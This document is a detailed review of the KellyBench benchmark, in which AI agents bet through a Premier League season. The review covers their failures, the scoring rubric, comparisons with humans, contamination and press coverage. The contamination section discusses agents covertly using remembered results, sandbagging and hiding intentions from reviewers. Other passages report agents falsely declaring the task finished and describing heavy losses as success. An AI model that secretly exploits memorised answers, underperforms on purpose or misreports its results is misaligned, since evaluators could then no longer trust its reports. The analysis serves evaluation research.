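**GLM-5's self-critiques.** In its best run, GLM-5 wrote three reports on its own failures. It attributed them to a fixed 25% draw rate, an overestimate of home advantage and poor forecasts for promoted clubs. With about £97 left, it noted that home teams it had given a 40% chance of winning were winning only about 30% of the time. It never corrected its forecasting model for any of these problems.

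Using a fixed 25% draw rate for every match was an error, though 25% is close to the historical average. It makes any draw at odds above 4.00 look profitable, but odds that long imply a lower chance of a draw than usual. For Burnley against Manchester City, where the draw was priced at 5.5, the fixed rate gives an edge of 37.5%, although the market's probability of a draw was only 17.2%.

The agent did take one useful step by requiring a larger apparent edge before betting, and its bankroll recovered from £93 to about £189. The stricter requirement may have limited the damage from a bad model, or the recovery may have been luck, but the faults the agent had identified remained.

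In several runs, Opus 4.6 recognised that its forecasts for promoted clubs were wrong but bet on them anyway. In one, it judged the apparent edge on a Burnley match implausible given the club's squad, then reasoned that it should follow its forecasting model because that was its chosen method.

The rules of the test partly explain this, because an agent that abandons a rules-based strategy risks being banned from betting and losing its bankroll. Opus may therefore have followed its model on a particular bet because overriding it for one match might have broken the rules. But the rules allow an agent to change its model or add a general rule for promoted clubs, as GLM-5 did for Luton, so they don't explain why Opus left its model unchanged for later matches.

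The Opus run that lost £28 on the opening day did act on its diagnosis. It replaced its original model with one that estimates how many goals each team will score, and it pulled the resulting probabilities towards the bookmaker's odds. The new model may not have had an edge, but the run shows that an AI model can find a fault in its work, choose a suitable fix and implement it.

Another Opus run found that betting on draws with a high apparent edge would have earned 15.4% on past matches, but it placed only ten such bets all season and finished 13.8% down. Grady and colleagues include this among Opus's failures to follow through. However, the strategy may not have been worth following, because the season had fewer draws than usual and the profit on past matches may have been luck. A GLM-5 run made the opposite mistake by adopting a strategy that had earned 2.62% on past matches without checking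 it on separate data.

### Breakdowns over long runs

Other failures had little to do with football or betting. In one run, Kimi K2.5 sent a few stray punctuation marks instead of a command, and did so about 50 times in a row. It noted in its reasoning that the command kept returning nothing and that it should try again properly, but then sent the same characters. The problem appeared as the text in the model's working memory grew long. This was the run in which it accidentally bet 98% of its bankroll on Burnley against Luton.

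In 8 of the 25 seeds, the agent declared the task complete while the season was still running. One Kimi run did so 39 times as its bankroll fell from £220 to £40. Another wrote six final summaries of the season, with the bankroll at about £149 in the first and £35 in the last. (The run finished with about £49, although its later bets were reportedly only a tenth of a penny each, so one of these figures may be wrong.)

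The harness may have helped such errors persist. An agent that restarts from a summary with the false claim that the season is over may act on that claim. Grady and colleagues do not report whether this happened. Either way, the agent could have checked with a single call to `view_matches`, which lists the next fixtures.

Stopping early does not always lose money in KellyBench, because an agent that wrongly believes the season is over and stops placing large bets keeps the rest of its money. The Kimi run with 39 declarations lost money because it kept betting with a model it had never updated.

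Some agents also misjudged how well they had done. The GLM-5 run that skipped Luton described a 55% loss as a "successful completion", and a bankrupt Gemini run concluded that it had met its objective. Another bankrupt Gemini run filled 3,500 lines by repeatedly checking the fixtures and its empty account.

### Judgement, tool use or memory?

Grady and colleagues count how often each failure occurred but do not separate the causes. One way to classify the failures is:

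| Failure | Seeds affected | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| No general handling of promoted clubs | 22 of 25 | Judgement |
| Failed to use the betting tools correctly | 13 of 25 | Tool use |
| Declared the season complete too early | 8 of 25 | Memory and failure to check |
| Never refitted the model | 7 of 25, or perhaps 14 | Judgement |

At least 8 of the 13 seeds with tool failures came from models other than Kimi. Those models still averaged more than 100 bets per season, so most of their runs probably recovered. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had no breakdowns on the scale of Kimi's, and better tool use alone probably would not have made them profitable.

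Kimi is harder to assess. Grady and colleagues attribute its failures mainly to infrastructure rather than strategy, which fits the run with 50 malformed commands. But in another run Kimi trusted a huge apparent edge on the bottom team in the league, and in a third it deliberately staked everything on one bet. More reliable tools would not have prevented either of these errors of judgement.

Newer models appear to have fewer breakdowns, but they still have trouble learning from feedback. *FM-Bench* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models manage a simulated football club for 20 years. At each of the roughly 340 to 400 decision points in a run, the agent started a new conversation with its own notebook and an up-to-date report on the club. All 15 models reached the end of every run, although the simulation let managers continue with a lower score after being fired. They stayed on task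 better than Kimi, which could be because the models were newer or because the memory system was different.

None of the 15 models learned the transfer market's hidden prices, even after hundreds of rejected bids. Each rejection raises the price a club will accept, but the models needed a median of 30 offers for each player they signed. Wang and colleagues also found opposite problems with the notebooks. Some agents kept adding notes without removing old ones, while others rewrote their whole plan every season.

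## Strategy quality and the comparison with humans

Luck can make a good strategy lose money over one season or a poor one turn a profit, so Grady and colleagues also graded the strategies themselves. They consulted people who had worked at leading funds that bet with statistical models, and wrote a rubric of 45 criteria worth a total of 52 points. A strategy's sophistication score is the percentage of those points it earns.

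They published only four of the criteria, to keep the test useful for longer:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Uses Kelly staking | 1 for full Kelly, 2 for fractional Kelly |
| Models how teams' abilities change | 1 for an exponential average or Elo ratings, 2 for a state-space model |
| Treats promoted teams specially | 1 |
| Corrects for false positives | 1 |

An exponential average gives the most weight to recent matches. An Elo rating rises after a win and falls after a loss, and changes more when the result is surprising. A state-space model treats a team's ability as a hidden quantity that drifts over time, and estimates both the ability and the uncertainty about it. The last criterion concerns inputs that look useful only by chance, because the agent tried so many.

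If no criterion is worth more than two points, 38 criteria must be worth one point and 7 must be worth two. Correcting for false positives therefore counts as much as handling promoted clubs, regardless of which would save more money.

| Model | Sophistication score | Points out of 52 | Average return | Log-loss gap to the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.5% | 13.8 | −11.2% | +0.016 |
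| GPT-5.4 | 22.3% | 11.6 | −7.9% | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | 17.3% | 9.0 | −51.6% | +0.054 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12.7% | 6.6 | −89.6% | +0.080 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 4.6 | −66.0% | +0.068 |

Outsiders cannot check these scores, because 41 of the criteria are secret. The paper also does not say who assigned the points or whether a second grader agreed. A grader who knew that a run had gone bankrupt might have marked its strategy more harshly.

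### Does a better score mean better results?

Grady and colleagues found a moderate, statistically significant correlation between a run's score and its return. About 8% of runs that scored 11 to 18 points went bankrupt, compared with about 55% of runs that scored 0 to 5. If those percentages cover the 25 main runs, they would correspond to one bankruptcy among about 12 high-scoring runs and five among nine low-scoring ones.

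The link between rubric scores and bankruptcy is partly circular. The rubric awards points for fractional Kelly staking, which also protects a bankroll from ruin, so bankrupt runs would tend to score low even if the other criteria were worthless. Grady and colleagues acknowledge this for bankruptcy, but it also applies to returns, because the size of a loss depends heavily on the stakes.

As with the link between adaptation and returns, better models may simply do well on both measures, and an early bankruptcy leaves less time to earn points. There are exceptions, such as the run that the paper describes as GPT-5.4's most sophisticated, which was also its worst.

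The log-loss gap is a better check because it measures the forecasts regardless of stake size. The two models with the highest sophistication scores had the smallest gaps, and the two with the lowest scores had the largest. That suggests the score reflects forecasting as well as staking, although five models are too few to be sure. Recalculating the correlation without the staking criteria would be a more direct test, but the paper does not report that calculation.

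The score reflects aspects of strategy quality that returns don't. For example, a season of penny bets would beat every model's average return but deserve almost no points.

Grady and colleagues also treat the low scores as evidence that the models had room to improve, even in an efficient market. This follows only if the techniques in the rubric would have made money at these odds. The evidence for that comes from a few comparisons with humans and an experiment in which Opus 4.6 saw the rubric.

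### The human bettors

Grady and colleagues recruited two people to test whether anyone could beat KellyBench. One, the "human quant", had two years' experience building football models. The other, an AI researcher, had five years' experience in deep learning but none in sports betting. Each had a week to build a predictive model. The third point of comparison is Dixon-Coles, a standard statistical model of football scores.

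| Strategy | Return | Bets | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human quant | +5.1% | 39 | 0.96 |
| AI researcher | −4.3% | 140 | −0.33 |
| GPT-5.4, average of five runs | −7.9% | 115 | −0.35 |
| Dixon-Coles | −15.4% | 249 | −0.90 |

The Sharpe ratio is the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns, so it measures gains or losses relative to risk.

The quant designed about 260 features (inputs to a forecasting model) and kept fewer than 10. At the usual 5% significance level, about 13 of 260 useless features would pass by chance on average. The quant therefore put a lot of work into choosing which past seasons to test on, setting significance levels and correcting for the number of tests. Even so, several features that had worked for a few seasons failed in the final test. The AI agents were often less careful. In 7 of the 25 runs, the results the model was supposed to predict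 leaked into its tests on past data or into its forecasts.

The quant called the task hard and the 5% margin "very unforgiving". The quant also thought the data, mostly public headline statistics, left only small edges to find. The quant had a week, and with more time would have built more features from the player statistics.

Grady and colleagues also list a strategy that always stakes 5% of the bankroll on the favourite, but they leave it out of their results table. If it bet on all 380 matches and lost the usual 5p per pound staked, its expected loss would be about 60% of the starting bankroll.

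### How Dixon-Coles works

Dixon and Coles (1997), in *Modelling association football scores and inefficiencies in the football betting market*, predict the number of goals each team will score. Their model gives every team an attack rating, α, and a defence rating, β, where a higher β means that the team concedes more. It also adds a home advantage, γ. When team *i* plays at home to team *j*, the expected goals for the home side, λ, and the away side, μ, are:

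log λ = γ + αᵢ + βⱼ

log μ = αⱼ + βᵢ

The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events, turns these averages into the probability that each team scores any given number of goals. Multiplying the two teams' probabilities gives the chance of each possible score, and adding up the chances of the scores in which the home team has more goals gives the chance of a home win. The model gives older matches less weight to keep the ratings current. It also adjusts the probabilities of 0–0, 1–0, 0–1 and 1–1, because treating the two teams' goals as independent tends to underestimate the chance of low-scoring draws.

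If the home team's expected goals are 1.5 and the away team's are 1.0, the chance of a draw is 26.0% without the adjustment and 27.5% with an adjustment of the size that *A Modified Glicko Model for Rating Soccer Clubs and National Teams Worldwide* (2026) estimates from its own data. The chance of more than 2.5 goals stays the same because the four scores whose probabilities are adjusted all have fewer than three goals in total, so the adjustment cannot help an agent with KellyBench's goals bets.

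Grady and colleagues describe Dixon-Coles as "seminal but outdated", because it handles changes in ability by giving old matches less weight. *Bayesian weighted discrete-time dynamic models for association football prediction* (2025) also calls this a simple approach, and prefers models whose attack and defence ratings can change over time. But Dixon-Coles is not a weak opponent. In *On the dependence in football match outcomes*, Petretta, Schiavon and Diquigiovanni (2021) say that the betting industry still uses it as a point of reference. They also found that, in 9,130 matches from five top European leagues, the two teams' goals were related in ways that its adjustment to four scorelines cannot capture.

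Dixon and Coles fitted their model to English matches from 1992 to 1995 and made a profit against bookmakers' odds for 1995–96. The model's loss in KellyBench might mean that bookmakers have improved since then, but each result covers only about one season. The loss is also no worse than the roughly 22% that a bettor with no skill would expect to lose by staking 2% of the bankroll on each of 249 bets.

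### Do AI models systematically underperform humans?

Grady and colleagues conclude that AI models are "systematically underperforming humans". Their evidence is one season's result from one quant and one AI researcher.

The quant made only about £11 on a £220 bankroll. According to the quant's own model, the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money over its 39 bets, and so a 62% chance of making a profit. A bettor with no skill who made 39 equal bets at odds of 2.00 would profit about 38% of the time. A profit is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely if the quant's model is right as if the quant was guessing, so this result is weak evidence that the quant had an edge.

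Betting rarely also limits losses. With 2% stakes, someone with no skill would expect to lose about 4% over 39 bets, which is better than any AI model's average return. The quant may have done well partly by recognising how few bets were worth making, which is a useful skill in this task but a different one from finding a large edge.

The AI researcher beat GPT-5.4's average by 3.6 percentage points, but that average has a standard error of at least 11 points. Their Sharpe ratios were almost identical. Three of the 25 AI runs earned more than the quant, and at least four did better than the AI researcher.

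The claim is more convincing for GLM-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5, which lost more than half their money on average. Neither person lost nearly that much, and a loss that large would have been unlikely for anyone who placed a moderate number of small bets.

The human lead is clearest in strategy quality. The quant scored 38 points on the rubric (73.1%), while Opus 4.6 averaged about 14. However, people from the quant's profession helped write the rubric, so the score partly measures how closely a strategy resembles a professional's. Grady and colleagues do not say whether the quant was among those who helped. They also give no score for the AI researcher, which would have shown whether someone from outside betting did better than the models by the same standard.

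*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people, recommends testing a large sample of humans under the same conditions as the AI, with the same instructions and tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. KellyBench gives the number of participants and a short description of each person's experience, but not how they were recruited.

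It is also unclear whether the people faced the same conditions as the agents. The quant's 39 bets cover at most 39 of the 120 matchdays, so either the one-bet rule did not apply or the count leaves out penny bets. The paper does not say whether the two people worked through the season day by day, as the agents did, or whether they used AI tools to write their code.

The paper contradicts itself about Dixon-Coles. It says in one place that both Dixon-Coles and the human researchers outperformed every AI model, and in two others that Dixon-Coles beat three of the five. The second claim is correct, because Dixon-Coles lost 15.4%, more than either GPT-5.4 or Opus 4.6. The mistake does not seem to be left over from version 1 of the paper, where both models' average losses were also below 15.4%.

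### Were the models held back?

A poor result can mean that the testers failed to get the best out of a model, a problem that researchers call under-elicitation. Grady and colleagues looked for it by changing the set-up for Opus 4.6 in three ways, with three runs each:

| Change | Sophistication score | Effect on returns |
|---|---|---|
| Library of research papers | 29.5%, unchanged | Average final bankroll fell |
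| Claude Code harness | Not given separately | Average final bankroll fell |
| Access to the rubric | 55.0% | Average return of −0.7% |

The unchanged score of 29.5% is the average of three ordinary Opus runs, whereas the 26.5% in the main results covers five.

To make up for the lack of internet access, Grady and colleagues gave Opus a long research report and more than 30 papers on football forecasting, expected goals and Kelly staking. Opus read the report but did not read all the papers thoroughly. The main change was that it used Dixon-Coles models more often, which Grady and colleagues take as a possible sign of poor "taste" in judging research. The result shows that making papers available is not enough to improve the strategy. It is weaker evidence about whether the knowledge in them would help, because Opus did not absorb much of it.

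**The Claude Code harness.** The Opus runs with Claude Code instead of ReSum tested whether an unfamiliar harness was to blame for the poor results. These runs also had the research library, according to the legend of the paper's chart, and no run tested Claude Code alone. Any difference from the ordinary runs could therefore come from either change or both. Opus was also the wrong model for testing whether the harness caused the worst failures, because it had no breakdowns on the scale of Kimi K2.5's. A better harness might have helped Kimi much more.

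Three runs can only reveal very large effects. If returns vary as much as they did in Opus's five main runs, comparing three runs with those five has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 60 percentage points. A change that turned an 11% loss into a 20% profit could easily be missed. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, recommends that researchers justify their number of runs and state the smallest effect they could detect, but the KellyBench paper does neither for these experiments. The first two tests make it unlikely that the papers or the harness would have greatly improved Opus's results, but they cannot rule out a smaller, useful improvement.

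When Opus could read the rubric, its score nearly doubled, though it still did not follow all of it. Some increase was inevitable because the rubric was both the instructions and the marking scheme. But an increase this large means that Opus could carry out many techniques it had not chosen on its own, so at least part of its problem was deciding what to do.

The effect on returns is much less certain. The average return improved by about 10.5 percentage points, but the standard error of that difference is about 18 points. An agent that bet a penny on each matchday and lost every bet would still do slightly better than a 0.7% loss. Opus may have lost less simply by risking less, since the rubric rewards cautious staking and Grady and colleagues do not report the number or size of the bets in these runs.

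Grady and colleagues suggest that a better prompt or a separate planning stage might bring some of the same benefit without giving the model the answers. They did not test teams of agents that divide the work, or systems like AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly generate programs, test them and improve the best ones. Such systems might suit the quant's method of designing hundreds of features and discarding nearly all of them, but without strict corrections they would also find more false positives.

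## Whether the models already knew the scores

The training data of all five models extends past the end of the 2023–24 season, so it probably includes the scores, the final table and perhaps even movements in the odds. Researchers call it contamination when a model picks up the answers to a test during training.

Grady and colleagues list three ways in which knowledge of the future could reach an agent:

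| Route | Example | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered results | Knowing that a team won a particular match | Instruction to follow a rules-based strategy |
| Remembered facts about the season | Knowing which club won the league | The same instruction |
| The internet | Downloading the scores | Blocked network access |

The network block is the only technical barrier. The other two routes are closed only if the agent obeys its instructions. These forbid betting on gut feeling and threaten a ban and the loss of the bankroll, but the betting tools cannot detect a remembered score, so someone has to read the records of each run. Grady and colleagues advise outside evaluators to do this and to disqualify agents that ignore the rule. A laboratory that trains on KellyBench can add a second language model to penalise such behaviour, but the standard version does not include one.

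### What GPT-5.4 remembered

In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that it had "knowledge up to 2026" and knew that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City. It noted that this pointed to bets on a City win and on more than 2.5 goals. It then decided that it had to rely on a reliable model, and followed its machine learning model's recommendations instead.

That decision was expensive. The odds on more than 2.5 goals were 1.67, so staking the whole £220 would have returned £367. The 67% gain would have been about twice the best return any run achieved over the full season.

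Even a partial memory of the results would be worth a lot. If an agent remembered one result in ten, knew which ones it remembered, and staked 10% of its bankroll on each of those 38 matches at odds of 2.00, it would turn £220 into about £8,200.

### Knowing the season but not the scores

An agent could also profit from knowing that the season was high-scoring. Matches in 2023–24 averaged 3.28 goals, compared with a historical average of 2.67. If goals follow a Poisson distribution and every match has the same expected number of goals, the chance of more than 2.5 goals is 50% at the historical rate and 64% at the actual one. A bookmaker who relied on the historical rate and added the usual margin would offer odds of about 1.90, and an agent that knew the actual rate could expect a profit of about 21% of its stake. Real bookmakers could adjust their odds during the season, so the true advantage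 was probably smaller.

The season also had 82 draws instead of the usual 97. Statistical models of football often raise the probability of a draw to match past results, and Grady and colleagues point out that a clever agent could quietly leave this adjustment out. KellyBench offers no bet against a draw, so the agent would have to back one of the teams. There were 298 matches with a winner, 5.3% more than the usual 283. If the odds assumed the usual number of draws, that surplus would have cancelled the bookmaker's margin almost exactly, so an agent with no other skill would have about broken even by avoiding draws.

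Several runs did the opposite of what knowing the scores would suggest. For example, one GLM-5 run used a fixed draw rate, and one Kimi K2.5 run estimated a huge edge in betting on Sheffield United, which finished bottom.

### The argument from poor results

Grady and colleagues conclude that the agents did not exploit what they knew. Their case has four premises:

1. An agent that used its knowledge effectively would have done well.
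2. The models did badly.
3. An agent that chose bets from memory would have to keep changing its rules to justify them, and the records show no such pattern.
4. Hiding the scheme would take sophisticated reasoning, but the agents' strategies were unsophisticated.

The first two premises are convincing evidence against large-scale use of remembered scores, because knowing even 38 results would have produced a fortune. They are much weaker evidence against slight help from memory, because a run that lost 8% but would have lost 20% without a few half-remembered results would look like an ordinary GPT-5.4 run.

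The three profitable runs therefore deserve the closest scrutiny. GPT-5.4's best run had a long losing streak before the £8.64 bet that rescued it, and it staked no more than its usual share on that bet. An agent that remembered the results would have avoided most of the losses and had good reason to stake more on the winner, so luck is the more plausible explanation.

A poor result could also come from sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. Grady and colleagues think this is unlikely because laboratories train their models to do well on tasks such as software engineering, but they do not rule it out. GPT-5.4 did not bet on a winner it knew, though it gave the rule as its reason. Losing money is therefore evidence that an agent did not use any knowledge of the scores, but not evidence that it had none.

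The third premise fits the weaker models best. All five GPT-5.4 runs changed their strategies, so for that model the question is whether the changes happened to favour the next matches' winners. Season totals are a bigger problem for the premise, because an agent could exploit them without changing its strategy, by choosing a high goals estimate in August and keeping it until May.

I would put least weight on the fourth.

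A model can leave out a draw adjustment by deleting one line of code, and this need not involve deception. It might choose a high goals estimate because it loosely associates the season with high scores, without stating that reason.

The agents' written reasoning may not reveal whether they used remembered scores. Grady and colleagues found no sign of cheating in the records, but they accept that future agents may hide their intentions. Without relying on what the agents wrote, researchers could compare the number of winning bets in each run with the number the odds implied. They could also ask each model for the season's scores beforehand, then see whether it bet better on the matches it remembered. The paper reports neither check. Its log-loss figures are some evidence, though weak, that the models didn't use remembered scores, which should have improved their forecasts. All five models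 forecast worse than the market on the bets they placed.

### Which way the bias runs

Accurately remembering the scores could only have helped the models bet, so it would have inflated their returns. Contamination therefore can't explain why every model lost money on average.

Comparisons are less reliable, because a model that remembers more of the season could rank above a better forecaster, and a newer model's improvement could come from memory. The two human bettors may have had the same advantage, since someone who builds football models could easily know that 2023–24 was a high-scoring season, and the paper describes no safeguard against this.

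The rule against intuition may have made the models look worse. It discourages an agent from using remembered scores, but also from using what any bettor knew in August 2023, such as the relative strength of Burnley's and City's squads. Opus 4.6 overrode doubts about Burnley that may have been based on such legitimate knowledge. An agent that could use this knowledge but had no memory of the season might have lost less.

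### Forecasting matches not yet played

The surest way to prevent contamination is to ask for forecasts before the matches take place. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) did this for all 104 matches of the tournament. Its test, WC2026-Agents, used four models with web search through their ordinary consumer interfaces. About 24 hours before each match, each model gave probabilities for the three possible results and could bet up to $100 of virtual money. After the match, it received the final score and assessed its own forecast.

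The betting market was a fifth competitor, and its probabilities came from bookmakers' odds with the margin removed. The Brier score in the table is the sum of the squared errors of the three probabilities, so lower is better. Giving each result a one-third chance scores 0.667.

| | Correct picks | Brier score | Log loss | Bets | Profit per dollar staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.471 | 0.806 | 73 | −18.1% |
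| GPT-5.5 | 68.3% | 0.473 | 0.814 | 55 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.483 | 0.820 | 103 | +3.7% |
| Grok, Expert Mode | 68.3% | 0.471 | 0.803 | 104 | +10.3% |
| Betting market | 68.3% | 0.469 | 0.807 | – | – |

The last column cannot be compared with KellyBench's returns, which measure the change in a bankroll. Each match here came with a fresh betting limit, so no model could go bankrupt.

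Ding and colleagues report that no model beat the market's Brier score. Grok and Claude did slightly better than the market on log loss, but the differences are small enough to call a tie. The models mostly seem to have followed the odds. All four made the same pick in 92% of matches, and their probabilities for the first-named team correlated with the market's at 0.97 to 0.99.

Their profits differed because they bet differently. Claude backed a result other than the market's favourite in 58% of its bets and lost 24% of the money staked on them. Grok did so only five times and made a 33% profit on those bets, which contradicts the paper's statement that betting against the market lost money for every model. *Foresight Arena*, a proposed forecasting benchmark by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), avoids ranking agents by trading profit because profit mixes accuracy with timing, bet sizing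 and appetite for risk.

Three of the four models made money, but the simple strategy of staking $100 on the favourite in every match would have too. It would have made $1,041, or 10% of the money staked, because favourites won more often than their odds implied. Grok made 10.3%, which is almost the same.

### How little one tournament can settle

A bettor with no skill who places 104 equal bets at odds of 1.60 with a 5% margin would expect to lose about 5% of the money staked, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. Results between −20% and +10% would be unremarkable, and that interval covers nearly the whole range of the four models' results. To distinguish a real 5% edge from zero, a bettor at these odds would need about 1,000 bets, or nearly ten World Cups.

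Rankings of forecasts are almost as fragile. *WORLDCUP ARENA* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to predict the same 104 matches. On average, the models picked the right result 63.9% of the time, against 64.4% for backing the favourite. Claude Opus 4.8 came first on a points system covering seven types of prediction, but it led in only 53.6% of 10,000 resamples of the matches. *AI World Cup 2026* (2026) scored predictions for the whole tournament. GPT-5.5 Thinking came first and was the only entry to name Spain as champion. Points from the knockout rounds ranged from 0 to 242, so a few correct predictions could decide the order.

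Companies also ran betting contests during the tournament. Neo News Today's *SpoonOS Arena pits eight LLMs against each other* describes one in which eight models started with a combined $4,000 and traded on Polymarket, a prediction market. Stair AI, which sells tools for auditing agents, ran another with 56 agents over 39 days. With that many entrants, some will profit by chance. If 56 agents with no skill each independently placed the 104 bets described above, about 15 would make a profit, and the best would make about 13% on the money staked.

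Another experiment, *Information Specialization and Constrained Synthesis in Multi-Agent LLM Forecasting* (Varghese, Bickmann and Sandmann, 2026), tested whether a model could forecast well without copying the odds. It gave Gemini 3.1 Pro several roles and told it not to consult betting odds. For each of the last 56 matches, the model named three likely scores. The version that concentrated on team news included the exact score 23 times, the same as the market, but its single most likely score was right 7 times, compared with 11 for the market's. The ban on odds was only an instruction, so this study has the same weakness as KellyBench's rule against intuition.

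Gemini 3.1 Pro's log loss was 0.013 worse than the market's on World Cup matches that it could not have remembered, and 0.068 worse on the Premier League bets it placed in KellyBench. If memory had greatly improved its KellyBench forecasts, the KellyBench gap should have been the smaller one. The comparison is rough, though, because Gemini could search the web during the World Cup, and its World Cup figure covers every match. The KellyBench figure covers only the bets it chose, where its errors were probably largest.

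### A live KellyBench

Grady and colleagues plan to introduce a live version once models start to perform well or show signs of cheating. If they wait until then, the first model to make a convincing profit will have bet on a season whose results may be in its training data, and confirming the result live could take most of another season. A live test is also hard to repeat, since a model released in March cannot bet on the previous August's matches.

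Replaying a more recent season would avoid some of these problems. The 2026–27 season began after all five models in the paper were released, so none of them could have learned its results in training. Once it ends, researchers could run those models through it as many times as they can afford, with network access still blocked.

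## Static tests, dynamic tests and the press reading of the result

Tim Bradshaw reported KellyBench's version 1 results in the Financial Times in April 2026, bringing the benchmark to the general public. Chengxi Taylor said in the AI Engineer talk that the story made the front page and that the mainstream interest surprised the company. Taylor said people took the losses as a sign that AI was not as good as they had thought.

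### How the story spread

El Cronista's *Los modelos de IA pierden hasta la camisa apostando en la Premier League* ("AI models lose their shirts betting on the Premier League") is a Spanish version of the Financial Times story. It describes the test accurately, including Grok 4.20's one bankruptcy and two unfinished attempts. It also suggests that the results offer some comfort to white-collar workers who fear losing their jobs to AI, and presents the study as a reason to temper Silicon Valley's excitement about AI that writes software with little human help.

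Ross Taylor encouraged that contrast. He told the newspaper that there was a lot of hype about automation but little measurement of AI in long-running settings. He said many common benchmarks were flawed because they used "very static environments" that bore little resemblance to the real world. He accepted that software engineering was valuable but said AI did very badly on real-world tasks.

The suggestion about jobs goes further than the paper. Grady and colleagues write that KellyBench measures "the gap that matters for real-world deployment of agentic AI systems", but their conclusions are about AI models and how to test them, and they make no forecast about employment.

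Ars Technica republished the story under a headline that singled out Grok, but Grok's result is the least informative about betting because the model did not finish two of its three runs.

Webull drew much broader conclusions. Its article notes that technology companies laid off nearly 80,000 people in the first quarter of 2026, with almost half of the cuts attributed to AI, and suggests that KellyBench casts doubt on companies' claims that AI made those cuts possible. It also applies the result to the "Citrini scenario", in which AI agents replace white-collar workers so quickly that they set off a credit crisis and falling prices. Traders on the prediction market Kalshi gave that a 23% chance, and the article suggests that the scenario may take longer to arrive if AI can't yet beat a football betting market. KellyBench didn't test any of the work the laid-off employees had done, so it can't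 show whether AI could replace them.

Both articles came out before version 1.1 and still carry the earlier figures. They report that Claude Opus 4.6 did best, but GPT-5.4 has since overtaken it. Webull also describes a 44-point sophistication rubric. The current rubric has 52 points, so scores from the two versions may not be comparable.

General Reasoning's own account was also imprecise. Chengxi Taylor told the conference audience that the company gave every model "100K" and that all of them lost money. In fact, the agents started with £220, and three runs made a profit. AI Engineer's written version of the talk corrects part of this by explaining that the £100,000 is a rescaled figure and that an average loss doesn't mean every run lost money.

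General Reasoning itself does not expect AI to stay bad at long tasks. Its profile on the website of its investor Entrepreneurs First says the next generation of models will build entire companies autonomously.

### Four ways for a task to be dynamic

"Static" and "dynamic" can refer to several properties of a task, and a task can be dynamic in one way and static in another:

| Property | More static | More dynamic | KellyBench |
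|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A few steps | Hundreds of connected decisions | Dynamic: 500 to 1,000 tool calls |
| Feedback | One score at the end | Results during the task | Dynamic: results after every matchday |
| Underlying process | Stays the same | Changes over time | Dynamic: teams and players change |
| Response to the agent | None | Other people or systems react | Static: scores and odds are fixed |

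Many coding tests are static in all or most of these ways. Grady and colleagues cite a task from Terminal-Bench 2, a test of command-line work, in which the agent has to implement a statistical method from a 1992 paper. The paper doesn't change while the agent works, and the agent gets its score only when it has finished.

Their example of an unchanging world is chess, where a knight moves the same way in every game. But a share can behave differently after the market changes, and an athlete can play differently after a long injury. Chess is still dynamic in the last of the four ways, because the opponent responds to every move. KellyBench is almost the opposite, since the teams change but nothing in the simulation reacts to the agent.

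In KellyBench, the agent's bets affect only its own bankroll. They don't move the odds or make later matches harder to predict, and no bookmaker restricts an agent that keeps winning. Benter, the horse-racing bettor, by contrast, had to limit his stakes because large bets worsened his odds.

The task is less dynamic than it looks because nothing reacts to the agent. The agent could write one program in August that adds each day's results, refits the forecasting model and calculates the stakes, and run it until May. The Dixon-Coles baseline works roughly like this, and it beat three of the five AI models with a strategy that stayed the same all season. A large part of the challenge is therefore to write a good program at the start, which is close to the kind of coding task that Taylor contrasts with KellyBench.

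Chengxi Taylor argued in the talk that current tests also leave out other people, who have their own beliefs and aims. KellyBench leaves them out too. Its odds reflect other people's judgement, but those people can't notice what the agent is doing and respond.

Fixed odds have an advantage for testing because every model faces exactly the same season. In a live market, agents could affect each other's prices, and nobody could repeat the test under identical conditions. Grady and colleagues also point out that a realistic simulation of financial trading would need a record of all the news available at each moment, which is hard to assemble without including later information. They see football as a useful middle ground because it has many similar matches and self-contained data.

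### From betting losses to jobs

Taylor's remarks and the newspaper's suggestion about white-collar work fit together into an argument:

1. The usual tests of AI are static.
2. Real work is dynamic.
3. AI models fail at KellyBench, which is dynamic.
4. They fail because it is dynamic.
5. AI is therefore further from automating long real-world work than the usual tests suggest.

The complaint about static tests is justified for many of the best-known ones. MLE-Bench, for instance, uses 75 data-science competitions with fixed data. *FIFA World Cup*, an LMU Munich article about AI football predictions, also says many established benchmarks set abstract tasks in highly simplified or static environments.

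By April 2026, however, there were plenty of exceptions. Grady and colleagues list several tests that ask models to forecast future events, and others in which models trade shares or cryptocurrencies. They argue that KellyBench adds to the forecasting tests because those mostly ask unrelated, one-off questions, which are less useful for judging whether an agent can keep turning forecasts into good decisions.

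Many jobs are dynamic in all four ways. A shop manager makes connected decisions for years, sees the sales figures every day, and deals with changing tastes and with competitors who respond to price cuts.

But many of the tasks that make up jobs are static. Translating a contract or fixing a software bug usually has a fixed brief and a finished product. An employer can also divide the work so that AI handles the static parts and a person handles the changes. That could eliminate many jobs even if no AI model could do a whole job alone.

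Feedback at work is also often more useful than feedback from betting. A manager who rejects a report can explain what is wrong with it, but a bettor learns very little from a lost bet, because good bets often lose.

### Beating a market is harder than most jobs

The models lost money, but profit is an unusually demanding standard. Most professional work only has to meet the client's needs. A bettor has to predict results more accurately than the odds, which already combine the judgement of bookmakers and other bettors, and by enough to cover the bookmaker's margin.

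One GPT-5.4 run's forecasts were only about 0.3% worse than the closing odds, measured by log loss. Coming that close to the best available forecast would be excellent work for a weather forecaster, but a bettor with the same record should expect to lose money if they can't identify the matches where the odds are wrong.

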